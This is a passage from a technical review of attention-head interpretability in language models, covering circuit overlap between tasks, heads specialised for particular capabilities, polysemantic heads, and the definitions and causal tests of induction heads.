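IOI and Colored Objects share far more heads than the other pairs of tasks do. But even the Greater-Than task, whose circuit the paper cites as fundamentally different, shares several times more heads with the other two than chance predicts. Three of its four shared heads are induction heads, which match repeated patterns. The fourth is a mover head that it shares only with Colored Objects. Some heads are apparently useful for many tasks, and a fair baseline has to include them.

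Four tasks are also too few to say what overlap is typical, and the researchers chose Colored Objects after noticing that it seemed to need the same strategy as IOI, selecting one item from a list of distractors. The 78% overlap shows that two tasks with different wording can share most of a circuit, but not how often this happens.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured overlap on a larger scale, using six tasks and five models of up to 4 billion parameters, and included whole MLP blocks as well as heads. With their main automated method, an average of 56% of the components in either of two tasks' circuits were in both, and the overlap was large even for unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions. On average, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. They object that studies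 such as the one on IOI and Colored Objects treat shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm, when every task may need those components.

The objection is weaker against the 78% figure than against Li and Subramani's own circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six of their tasks are MLP blocks, and one of the three heads is an attention sink. The 78% figure excludes MLPs, and the greater-than and capitals tasks provide at least a small check on whether every task uses the same heads. However, Li and Subramani also found that results depend heavily on the search method. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits that shared only 23% of their union, a smaller overlap than a single method gave for two different tasks. An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without comparison tasks analysed in the same way.

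Two tasks can also use the same operation when their most important heads overlap little. When Merullo and colleagues repeated the first patching step in larger versions of GPT-2, IOI and Colored Objects shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL act as movers on both tasks, and a fifth acts as a negative mover on both. The model has several heads that can copy, and different ones contribute most to each task.

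### The same head with different output

A list of shared heads doesn't show whether each head does the same thing in both tasks. In GPT-2 Medium, there is direct evidence that many do. The mover heads copy in both tasks, and the most important early heads score highly for induction and duplicate-token behaviour on standard tests that use random repeated tokens. In other models, a shared head can write something different in each task.

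In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the unembedding matrix to see which words each head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes. One head, L16H25, promotes "cities" and similar words when the model has to name a capital, and "companies" when it has to name the company behind a product.

This difference affects the model's answers. The researchers took the average output of such heads on one task and patched it into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't specify a task. Outputs from differently worded prompts for the same task raised accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not have this effect, although related tasks share many of these heads. A label based on the first task, such as "city head", would therefore be wrong for the second. The label "writes the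 kind of answer the task requires" covers both and is still specific enough to test.

A head can also respond to different information while the prompt stays the same. Mohapatra and Bassett edited an early activation so that a model answered about a different fact from the one named in the instruction. The same later heads then responded more to that other fact.

Shared heads may also reflect a shared answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises this problem for two of its tasks, which both end in "yes" or "no", so the heads they share might combine evidence or only produce the answer. It warns against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting. IOI and Colored Objects both end with a word copied from the prompt, which explains why they share mover heads. This is still reuse of an operation, but the operation may be less useful for tasks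 that need other kinds of answer.

### Searches that find different heads

Searches on related tasks sometimes return different lists of heads, which suggests that each task has its own mechanism. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) examines such a case in contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to repeat words from earlier in the prompt. For example, given "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", a model becomes more likely to answer "Tokyo". Niu and colleagues had earlier found heads whose ablation reduces entrainment, and concluded that these heads are largely specific to one relation, such as that between a country and its capital.

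Zheng and Shi tested 19 relations in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Their search gave each head a switch and trained the switches to increase the right answer's lead over the distractor, with a penalty for turning off many heads. They kept the 80 highest-ranked heads. They ran the search separately on each relation, each of four families of relations, and a mixture of all 19.

The mixed search and a single-relation search had 32.84 heads in common on average, compared with 6.25 expected by chance (80 × 80 / 1,024). The paper also reports that 75 of the 80 mixed-search heads appeared in at least one single-relation list. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 19 random lists of 80 heads each would include about 63 of them.

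The ablations make a stronger case for a common core. Zheng and Shi measured recovery as the gain in the right answer's lead, divided by the lead that the distractor had taken away:

| 80 heads ablated | Recovery |
|---|---|
| From the search on all relations | 1.464 |
| From the search on the tested relation | 1.404 |
| Selected most often by single-relation searches | 1.350 |
| From the search on the tested family | 1.306 |
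| Rarely selected by single-relation searches | 0.082 |
| Random | −0.091 |

Heads that recur across the searches account for most of the effect, and those that only a few searches select contribute almost nothing. Heads found on one relation still gave a higher recovery on that relation (1.404) than on others in the same family (0.96) or in other families (0.84). The main findings also held in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

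A recovery above 1 means the ablation did more than undo the distractor's effect, so these numbers overstate how precisely the heads account for entrainment. In a less disruptive test, Zheng and Shi replaced the heads' outputs at the answer position with those the same heads produced when the question had no distractor. This replacement recovered 60.4% of the lost lead for the mixed-search heads and 6.5% for the rarely selected heads.

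The searches also differed in their side effects. Before ablation, the right answer was among the model's top three in 82.9% of relation questions without a distractor. Ablating the mixed-search heads left this at 84.1%, while ablating the country and capital heads lowered it to 72.3%. The paper attributes the drop to searches on one relation also catching heads that the model needs to complete that relation. If so, calling every head on the list an "entrainment head" would hide the role some of them play in completing the relation.

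The study doesn't identify the operation that the common core performs. Copying an earlier answer is the obvious candidate, but ablation alone can't confirm it. All 19 relations use a true statement followed by a question in the same form, so some of the core may depend on that arrangement.

### The case for specialised heads

The vision-language study mentioned earlier, *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, labels the top 10% of heads for each of eight functions. It finds that 18% of the labelled heads take part in several functions, and describes these heads as bridges between reasoning processes. If the eight selections were independent, about 33% of the labelled heads would have more than one function. If the 18% uses the same cut-off, the functions share fewer heads than chance predicts, which is evidence for specialisation rather than bridging.

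However, the method favours specialised heads. Each probe learns to distinguish one function from the other seven, so a head that behaves identically in all eight would not help the probe. The study's ablations provide more direct evidence. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, suppressing the maths heads reduced the score on maths questions to zero, compared with 66% after suppressing the same number of random heads.

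Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, report that some capabilities depend on very few heads. To avoid testing heads one at a time, they ablated random subsets, often in as few as 100 runs, and fitted a simple model to the results:

accuracy ≈ baseline + sum of the effects of the ablated heads

The fit penalises non-zero effects, so only a few heads end up with large ones. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after ablation of the top five heads for each capability. The figures in brackets are the changes in general ability, averaged over four standard tests:

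| Capability | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | −40.6 (−1.0) | −60.5 (−1.0) |
| Writing code | −11.7 (−0.7) | −34.9 (−3.7) |
| Swearing | −80.0 (−0.5) | −61.2 (−0.3) |
| Rhyming | −18.3 (−2.7) | −27.7 (−3.6) |

In the Llama model, two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, account for 35 of the 40.6 points lost on maths. Ablating the heads found on word problems also lowered performance on plain arithmetic by 60.2 points, so their effect isn't limited to one dataset. Some other results are less stable. For swearing in Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviation across three runs of the search was about 30 points.

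These results are hard to reconcile with a model that uses the same heads for everything, but Bair and colleagues removed the most widely shared heads before measuring specialisation. Ablating L1H29, one of these "universal heads" in Llama-3.1-8B, lowered scores by 81.3 points on maths, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on the general tests. The model also did poorly when the researchers kept the specialised heads and ablated most of the others, so the specialised heads are not enough on their own. The four general tests all offer a fixed choice of answers, so they might not reveal a specialised head's second role in, say, copying names from a prompt.

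The paper suggests that larger models have more specialised heads. Its maths results don't show a steady trend, since the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, lost only 23.3 points. Tests of factual knowledge support the claim better. In the two smaller Llama models, ablating a single head reduced accuracy to chance on a broad knowledge test and on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but hardly changed scores on the other general tests. All the affected tests are multiple choice, so the head probably handles the format of the questions rather than their subject. The researchers found no such head in the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

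The evidence for task-specific components is strongest for arithmetic, because Li and Subramani found the same exception with a different method. Ablating the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. Even here, the label "maths head" describes a task role. Earlier work that Bair and colleagues cite found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second. Picking out a number by its position in an expression is simpler than arithmetic, and a model might do it wherever the order of two items matters.

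## Heads that perform several unrelated operations

The two arithmetic heads in Llama-3.1-8B may only need to be renamed for the simple step they perform, but other attention heads seem to need more than one name. A head is polysemantic if it performs several unrelated operations. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) lists polysemanticity among the fundamental limits of naming heads after tasks. There is good evidence that polysemantic heads exist, but it is harder to say how common they are, because a head that performs one general operation can easily appear to perform several.

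### Why a head has room for more than one operation

Many neurons are polysemantic too, but a head's output can vary much more than a neuron's, which is always a multiple of one fixed vector. If a neuron responds to both poetry and dice, later components receive a multiple of the same vector in both cases, so they need input from other neurons to distinguish the two. The direction of a head's output, however, depends on what is at the attended position. A head can write in as many independent directions as the rank of W_OV, which can be as high as 64 in GPT-2 Small. It could therefore write information about poetry in one direction and about dice in another, and later components could read either from this head alone.

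Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition but a neuron cannot, because by their definition a neuron is in superposition if other neurons are needed to separate its meanings. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a 2024 forum post, defines superposition more narrowly, as representing more features than the activations have dimensions. Under that definition, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons might represent two features whose directions are diagonal to the neurons' own. Each neuron would respond to both features, although two dimensions are enough for two features. The disagreement is about the word, since later components would still have to combine both neurons to tell the features apart.

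The QK circuit can also perform several operations. A head's attention weights add up to one, so the head can follow a rule such as "attend to A if present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score. Luger and colleagues don't know how often heads do this. They studied the score between one pair of tokens at a time, an approach that would miss any rule that depends on competition between tokens.

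### Two early cases

One of the first detailed cases was head 1.4 in a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs. In a circuit for completing Python documentation, this head attended to the last few tokens in some parts of the prompt and acted as an induction head in others. To see what else it did, researchers sampled 5,000 prompts from the model's training data of web text and code. They sorted about 5 million rows of the head's attention pattern, one per token position, and assigned a row to a behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of it.

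Attention to the last few tokens was the most common behaviour, followed by inactive rows, where the head attends to markers at the start or end of a text, and then by rows that fitted no category. For two kinds of newline token, about 87% of rows fitted no category. The researchers believed that most of these rows ran from one indented line to a more deeply indented one.

They then wrote prompts for three of the behaviours and tested whether the model needed the head. At one position at a time, they forced it to attend only to the marker at the start of the text. The table shows the effect at the position where each behaviour occurs:

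| Behaviour | Prompts | Model ranks the right token first | Mean probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a line with bigger indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to the last few tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

The same intervention at other positions had little effect. The model therefore relies on this head in all three situations, which attention patterns alone could not have shown. The evidence that the head performs three separate operations is weaker. The researchers made no real progress in understanding how it implements the behaviours, and they didn't examine whether it writes something different in each situation. They guessed that using one head for many purposes saves parameters.

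In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied both what a head writes and what it does on ordinary text. They focused on heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". To find these heads, they passed a token through the embedding, the first MLP block, the head's OV matrix and the unembedding, then checked whether the next item scored higher than every other item in the sequence. A head counted as a successor head if it passed this test for more than half of the tokens in eight sequences, which included numbers, months and letters. They found such heads in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters.

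The strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B is L12H0. Gould and colleagues sampled 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, and replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average. Where this made the prediction worse, they sorted the cases by what the head attended to and what the correct token was. Succession, or predicting the next item in a sequence, accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit. The head also helped complete acronyms, such as predicting "MT" after "You are using Microsoft Test Manager (". The other two categories were copying an earlier token and "greater-than" behaviour, which is predicting a later item in a sequence that isn't the immediate successor. The remaining 28.7% of the benefit fitted none of the four categories.

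These are probably not four separate operations. The test of the OV circuit showed that L12H0 favours later items in a sequence over earlier ones, even when the later item is not the immediate successor. Raising "third" after "first" may therefore be part of the same operation as raising "second", in a context where a different word is correct. Acronyms are harder to explain this way, and Gould and colleagues considered the combination of succession and acronyms the cleanest example of polysemanticity then known in a language model. The two behaviours can also compete in one context, since "the First Limited Corporation," might continue with "Second" or "FLC".

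There is good evidence that the head counts up in months and in numbers the same way, although the two tasks look different. A sparse autoencoder on the output of the first MLP block found features for the last digit of an item's place in its sequence. The feature for 2, for example, is present in "2", "32", "February", "second" and "twelve". A classifier trained only on numerals correctly identified this digit for 94 of 102 items from the other sequences. When the researchers subtracted the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head's top ordinal became "eighth". The same edits failed on days of the week and letters, so these features don't explain everything the head does with sequences. But for numbers and months, the shared features are a much better reason to use one label than the fact that people call both tasks counting.

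### A census of GPT-2 Small

Neither case says how many heads are polysemantic. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated this for all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. They trained one sparse autoencoder per layer on the outputs of its 12 heads, joined end to end into a single vector before the final linear map of the attention layer. Each feature direction d_i then consists of 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature:

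share of head k in feature i = ‖d_i,k‖ / sum over all heads j of ‖d_i,j‖

For each head, they took the ten features with the highest share and inspected the texts that activate them, along with the tokens each feature draws on and promotes. If all ten features were closely related, they counted the head as a single-role candidate. Only 14 heads passed, so they estimated that about 90% of heads perform at least two tasks.

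The 14 candidates include two heads from the IOI circuit. All ten features of head 4.11 fit its label, "previous token head". The features of head 9.9, one of the name movers, mostly involve copying, usually but not always of names, and some involve induction. This supports the general label over "name mover", the label from the IOI task. Some other IOI heads showed no features that matched their roles in the circuit, perhaps because those roles are a small part of what they do.

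Ten features are a small sample, and the highest-ranked ones may all reflect a head's most obvious role and miss its weaker ones, so a set of closely related features is only weak evidence that the head has a single role. The ranking also favours features that one head writes almost alone, so it misses behaviour that several heads produce together. For both reasons, the true share of polysemantic heads could be higher than 90%.

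The true share of polysemantic heads could also be lower than estimated, because a person had to judge whether each head's ten features were related, and some of those judgements could have gone the other way. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 raise the scores of words that suit the topic of the text. The researchers counted the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but they acknowledged that it could also be a general "context" head. Another eight heads were counted as polysemantic only because one or two features didn't fit with the rest. Some features may also have looked unrelated only because nobody understood them. In samples of 30 features per layer, people could interpret 80% on average, and only 60% in layer 8.

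The autoencoder can also make one operation look like many. Each feature is a fixed direction, so an operation that can write many tokens becomes many features. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "'board' is next by induction", each for a different token. Researchers recognise such a group at once because they already know about induction, but a similar group produced by an operation nobody has named yet would probably look like unrelated features.

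The researchers checked one head without the autoencoder. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and that it completes links after text such as "pic.twitter.com/". They wrote prompts for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Ablating 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks. Copying can't explain the second result if the link ends in random characters that haven't appeared before, so this head probably performs two operations. But it is only one of about 130 heads, and they didn't repeat the check on the others.

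### Several operations or one misunderstood operation

In a forum discussion of induction heads, Christopher Olah of Anthropic distinguished between misdescribing a component's single operation and finding that it performs several unrelated ones. This distinction applies to all these cases. For example, a researcher might call a neuron a golden retriever detector and later find that it detects U-shaped floppy ears, which several breeds of dog have. The label was wrong, but the neuron only ever did one thing. Another commenter had cited evidence that induction heads do more than the standard account describes. Olah replied that this evidence mostly refined the description of one operation and did not show that the heads perform unrelated ones.

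The correct description may also involve a concept the researcher doesn't have. A reader of *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagined a direction in a model that tracks the entropy of a physical system. Someone who knows little thermodynamics would call it polysemantic, because it would seem to respond to heat and, for no obvious reason, to two gases mixing.

The choice of categories can have the same effect. The Mistral-7B census in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* used twelve operations and rated one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. Several of these operations were only ranges of distance, such as 2–8 tokens back and 9–16 tokens back. Attention tends to spread smoothly over distance, so a head that only reads nearby text would count as performing several operations. After the twelve operations were merged into four families,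 191 heads became nearly pure, but 674 still combined local reading with reading from distant text.

Olah also noted that it is hard to tell a head with one operation from a head with one strong operation and a few weak ones. For many purposes this doesn't matter, because the weak operations interfere only slightly with an analysis of the main one. A label is much more misleading if it describes a minor operation. In Anthropic's early days, Olah looked for components that handle arithmetic by studying only arithmetic expressions, and soon found a partial explanation. It failed on the full training data, where the components were doing other things, often as their main activity. The investigation was casual, but it shows that a label can fit every example in a study and still describe a less important part of what a component does.

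Knowing whether a head's weights treat different inputs alike helps to determine whether it performs one operation or several. Luger and colleagues used the HeadVis viewer to examine this in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, and found a different result for each of three heads.

### A head for line widths, years and word pieces

Earlier work at Anthropic found an early-layer head that helps the model keep track of the width of a line of text. It attends from one newline to a previous one and uses information from other heads that count characters. In ordinary text, Luger and colleagues saw the same head do two other things. The model's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second token to the first. The head also often attends from a later piece of a long word to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to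 "interpret" in "interpretability". Nearly all the examples they examined fitted one of these three behaviours.

The three behaviours could be a single operation if tokens that look different to a person produce similar activations in the head. Luger and colleagues checked this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They selected the pairs of tokens for which the head writes the largest output, then ran PCA separately on the query vectors, key vectors and outputs for those pairs. In all three analyses, the newlines, years and word pieces formed separate clusters. The researchers had labelled the points using simple rules about the tokens, not the PCA, so the labels couldn't have produced the clusters.

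Luger and colleagues use PCA only to generate hypotheses, because the clusters it shows may not match the head's operations. Two clusters may lie far apart along a direction that has no effect on where the head attends. Two operations may also appear as one cluster if they differ only in directions that the first few components leave out. In principle, the plots could be completely misleading for some heads, but the team has found them useful in practice.

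The first concern matters for this head because, with both years and word pieces, the head attends from a later piece of a split unit to an earlier one, which might be a single operation. The clusters alone don't rule this out, because numerals and parts of words would probably have different activations anyway. The head's weights provide some further evidence that the operations are separate. The features that the head treats as most similar to a feature for years are all about years. If the head linked the pieces of anything the tokenizer had split, features for word pieces should appear there too. The case for at least two operations is therefore strong, and the case for three is reasonably good.

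Even a correct list of a head's operations can describe one of them wrongly. The researchers explained the attention between the two parts of a year by splitting the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. The largest contributions came from a feature for the token "1" and a feature for the particular three digits, which suggested that the head would link the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, so the label "links the two parts of a year" is wrong for 1987 to 1999. Neither the attention patterns nor the features had revealed this limit.

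### The answer selection head

A second example comes from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked the model when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. A small group of heads attended to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature on its tokens, and copied the letter B to the output. Weakening this feature on B and adding it to another option changed the model's answer. The researchers caution that they label heads by their role on the prompt under study, and don't expect the heads to play only that role elsewhere.

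Luger and colleagues found that none of the texts that most strongly activated the answer selection head were multiple-choice questions. Some came from a function that classifies the sentiment of text, and others from a dialogue between two speakers. The attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what these texts had in common. PCA didn't help either, because the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud.

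In every example the researchers examined, the OV circuit copied content from the attended position. The QK circuit matched a feature marking some content as relevant with a feature indicating that the model was about to produce that content. But the features differed completely between kinds of text. For instance, the query feature for multiple choice never occurred together with the key feature for sentiment. The head might therefore perform one general operation, or many separate ones that happen to follow the same pattern.

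To investigate, Luger and colleagues used virtual weights, which show how a head's own matrices relate features to each other, whether or not the features ever occur together. They passed the "correct answer" feature through the part of the QK circuit that produces keys, and did the same with other features. They then compared the results:

similarity of features f and g for the head = cosine(f · W_K, g · W_K)

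The attention score is the product of a query and a key, so if two features produce nearly the same key, the head will respond to them in nearly the same way, whatever the query. The features with keys closest to that of "correct answer" were others that mark content as relevant, in many contexts besides multiple choice. These features are nearly at right angles to each other in the residual stream, so the similarity comes from the head. The queries showed the same pattern. In the line-width head, by contrast, a feature for years had only other features for years as its neighbours.

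Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head performs one operation, identifying what the model is about to mention, which helps the model repeat earlier content. They aren't fully convinced, partly because they looked at only a handful of examples. A bigger problem is that "relevant content" is too vague to test, since almost any token the head attends to could count as relevant after the fact. An exact description would let them check every example in a dataset and count the exceptions. Klein's objection to "sensorimotor integration" also applies here, that a label can cover every case because it excludes so little. The virtual weights are better evidence of a single operation than the label is, because they could have shown that the head keeps these features apart.

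The result also casts doubt on the census of GPT-2 Small. If a similar head existed there, its ten highest-ranked features might concern quiz answers, sentiment labels and speakers' names. An annotator who saw only those features could reasonably have called the head polysemantic. Nobody has rechecked the 130 heads with virtual weights, so it is unclear how many resemble the line-width head and how many resemble this one.

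### A head that avoids members of the same set

The third head attends mostly between names of places, and sometimes people and sports teams. Some examples contradicted the obvious guess that it links a team or place to the people and things that belong to it. In one text, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. In a test sentence, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, but not to Modrić, who did.

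Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all are in one country, when one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to the others. By chance, this would happen about 20% of the time. The QK circuit explains the result. After the researchers subtracted the averages, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about zero with those of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a positive similarity of 0.17, so the head reverses the sign. This lowers the scores of the matching cities, which is enough to leave the foreign one with the most attention, so the head doesn't need to detect the odd one out. The researchers call the mechanism "same-set suppression".

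On ordinary text, the rule was much harder to recognise than the behaviours of the line-width head. Some examples did not involve places, and others showed attention between places in the same region, with no odd one out.

One confusing example did fit. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a". The pair of features that contributed most to the attention score was one for Ivory Coast at "Ivory" and one for Zambia at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at "a". The later head was responding to these features, which can't be seen from the tokens.

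When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, well above the value for Zambia but far below the value for Ivory Coast, so something besides suppression of the same country must affect the score. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated part of what the head does with places. They don't say whether the rest is a second operation or a more general version of the first.

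Three heads are too few to show how often each result occurs. Luger and colleagues chose the line-width head because its behaviours separated clearly, but they found it without much searching and expect to find more like it. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability data, where other researchers can look for similar cases. However, the open-source release of HeadVis doesn't let users enter their own sentences, which is how Luger and colleagues tested their guesses about the third head.

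### Operations that span several heads

A more direct test of polysemanticity would be to split a head into simpler heads that each perform one operation, and check that together they reproduce the original. This test assumes that each operation is contained within a single head. If an operation spans several heads, each head contains only a fragment of it, and a head with fragments of several operations would look polysemantic even under close examination.

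In May 2026, Luger and colleagues suspected that some operations are spread across several heads, but knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. They wanted to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026) comes closer to providing an example. It breaks a model's weights into small parts that can span several heads, and reports that the parts in attention layers usually do. In one layer, it traces how three behaviours are divided among the heads. One of them, attention to the previous token, is often easy to see in a single head, so it may not meet Luger and colleagues' standard. Still, if most operations span several heads, the number of operations per head partly reflects how the model's designers divided the layer.

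## The induction head: one label, several definitions and uses

Attention to the previous token is also the first step of induction, which gives the field's best-known head label its name. "Induction head" first referred to one precise mechanism in a toy model. Researchers now apply the label to heads in models with billions of parameters, including heads that match rhymes, help translate words or signal that a name has occurred before.

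Suppose a text has mentioned "Mr. Dursley" and the model has now reached "Mrs. Durs". If the tokenizer splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley", the right continuation is "ley". In the usual notation, A B ... A, "urs" is A and "ley" is B. Elhage and colleagues described a mechanism that uses two heads in different layers:

1. At the first "ley", a previous token head attends to "urs" and adds information about it to the vector at "ley".
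2. At the second "urs", the induction head's query represents the current token, and its key at each earlier position represents the token before that position. Query and key match at "ley", so the head attends there.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "ley", which raises its logit.

A one-layer model can't do this, because step 2 needs the output of step 1. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

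GPT-2 seems to produce the same result through a different mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies that token's position. The induction head then shifts the position forward by one and attends to B. In this version, the earlier head behaves like the duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit.

### Mechanism and behaviour

*Some common confusion about induction heads*, a forum post, notes that the field uses the name in two senses. Elhage and colleagues defined induction heads by the mechanism above. Olsson and colleagues defined them by behaviour, because they wanted to study larger models whose weights they could not analyse in the same way. Their test gives the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning that could help with prediction, so a head that predicts the repeat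 must be relying on the repetition.

Each head gets two scores. The prefix-matching score covers the QK circuit:

prefix matching = average over i of the attention from the second copy of token i to the first copy of token i + 1

The copying score assesses the OV circuit by measuring how much the head raises the logit of the token it attends to, relative to other tokens. An induction head should score highly on both this and the prefix-matching score, but many studies use only one. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) ranks heads by prefix matching alone, and acknowledges that identifying a true induction head would require checking its mechanism.

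A head can easily meet the behavioural definition without using the two-head mechanism, as the GPT-2 heads that work by shifting a position do. The reverse should be rare, since a head that implements the mechanism will normally show the behaviour. Some heads also pass only half of the behavioural test. Olsson and colleagues describe one in a 13-billion-parameter model that scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. A literal copying head in the same model scores 0.75 and 0.89. Prefix matching alone would rank the first head as the better induction head, although it contributes much less to literal copying.

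Even high scores on both measures are weak evidence of a head's role in ordinary text. In GPT-2 Small, the IOI induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 and the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are all in the top 10% for both scores, so all four are induction heads by the behavioural definition. In the IOI circuit, however, 5.5 and 6.9 flag the repeated name, while 9.6 and 9.9 copy the other name. The forum post suggests a possible explanation, which is that some heads may use context in complicated ways on natural text and fall back on induction when a random sequence leaves nothing else to use.

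A low score doesn't rule out induction either. In a comment on the post, its author reports finding heads in GPT-2 Small that depend heavily on distant context but score low on the induction tests. It is unclear what these heads do, but they might perform a form of induction that only works on meaningful text.

### How much the simple mechanism explains

Redwood Research tested the mechanistic account with causal scrubbing, which treats an explanation as a claim about which activations don't matter. If the explanation is right, replacing those activations with ones from another text should leave the model's behaviour unchanged. *Causal Scrubbing* introduces the method, and *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies it to two heads in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs.

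The researchers measured the loss, which is the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. They used only texts ending in tokens after which induction tends to be useful. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the outputs of both induction heads came from an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. An explanation's score is the share of this gap that it restores:

loss recovered = (0.213 − loss under the explanation) / 0.053

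The simple account allows the query to depend only on the current token, the key only on the previous token head, and the value only on the attended token. It recovered 35% of the loss. The researchers then allowed the induction heads more of their real inputs, one step at a time:

| Inputs that the explanation allows | Query only | Key only | Value only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
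| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adds the last three tokens for query and key | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Adds the full output of the previous token head and of three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

In each row, multiplying the three separate figures gives almost exactly the combined one (0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 ≈ 0.36 for the simple account). The low total therefore seems to come from three separate gaps, the largest in the query. The simple account gets the copying nearly right but omits too much of how the head finds the token to copy. For example, the head may respond more strongly when two tokens match, as "D" and "urs" both do in the Dursley example. The 91% figure comes from an explanation that leaves several heads unanalysed. A version that specifies more of what those heads do recovered 89%.

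These refinements support Olah's view that such evidence mostly improves the description of one operation, but they don't show that induction is all these heads do. The texts favoured induction, and the recovered share was lower when the researchers included all tokens. The post says that the heads probably do other things too. The percentages also aren't true fractions, since a bad explanation can score below zero and another can exceed 100%, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that induction accounts for 35% of what an induction head does.

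An earlier Redwood test, published as a comment on Olsson and colleagues' paper, gave a higher figure because it checked only where an induction head attends, not how the head computes its attention pattern. The researchers replaced that pattern with an ideal one, which attended only to the first token of the text and to exact matches. This recovered about 65% of the loss caused by ablating the head, and allowing two-token matches added another 10 percentage points.

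Heads in the same layer can also differ in which B they attend to when A has occurred several times, a case neither definition addresses. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a Shakespeare phrase seven times in a row. In layer 15, head 1 mostly attended to the latest repetition, head 6 to the first, and head 4 to all of them about equally. When they scrambled the words of the third repetition, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. In another test, they mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase, and head 7 came to attend mainly to earlier copies of the same version. Saanum and Schulz suggest that an adaptive learning mechanism may be responsible. Matching on several tokens at once would be a simpler explanation, since it would also separate the versions.

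### Rhymes and other inexact matches

In induction, the two A's can be different tokens. Luger and colleagues found that in Claude Haiku 3.5, induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers often match on something more abstract. One head matches rhymes. When a line of verse ends in "dream" and a later line ends in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". This can't be standard induction, because "gleam" hasn't occurred before.

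The largest contribution to the rhyming head's attention score came from a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, paired with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break, as in literal induction, so only this head's QK circuit is fuzzy. Other heads match words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists, but the paper gives a full breakdown only for the rhyming head.

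A good label for all these heads would be "copies what followed something similar". It names an operation, and we can test it by changing the similarity and checking whether the head still attends to the same place. The usual induction score would miss many of these heads because it counts only exact matches between tokens.

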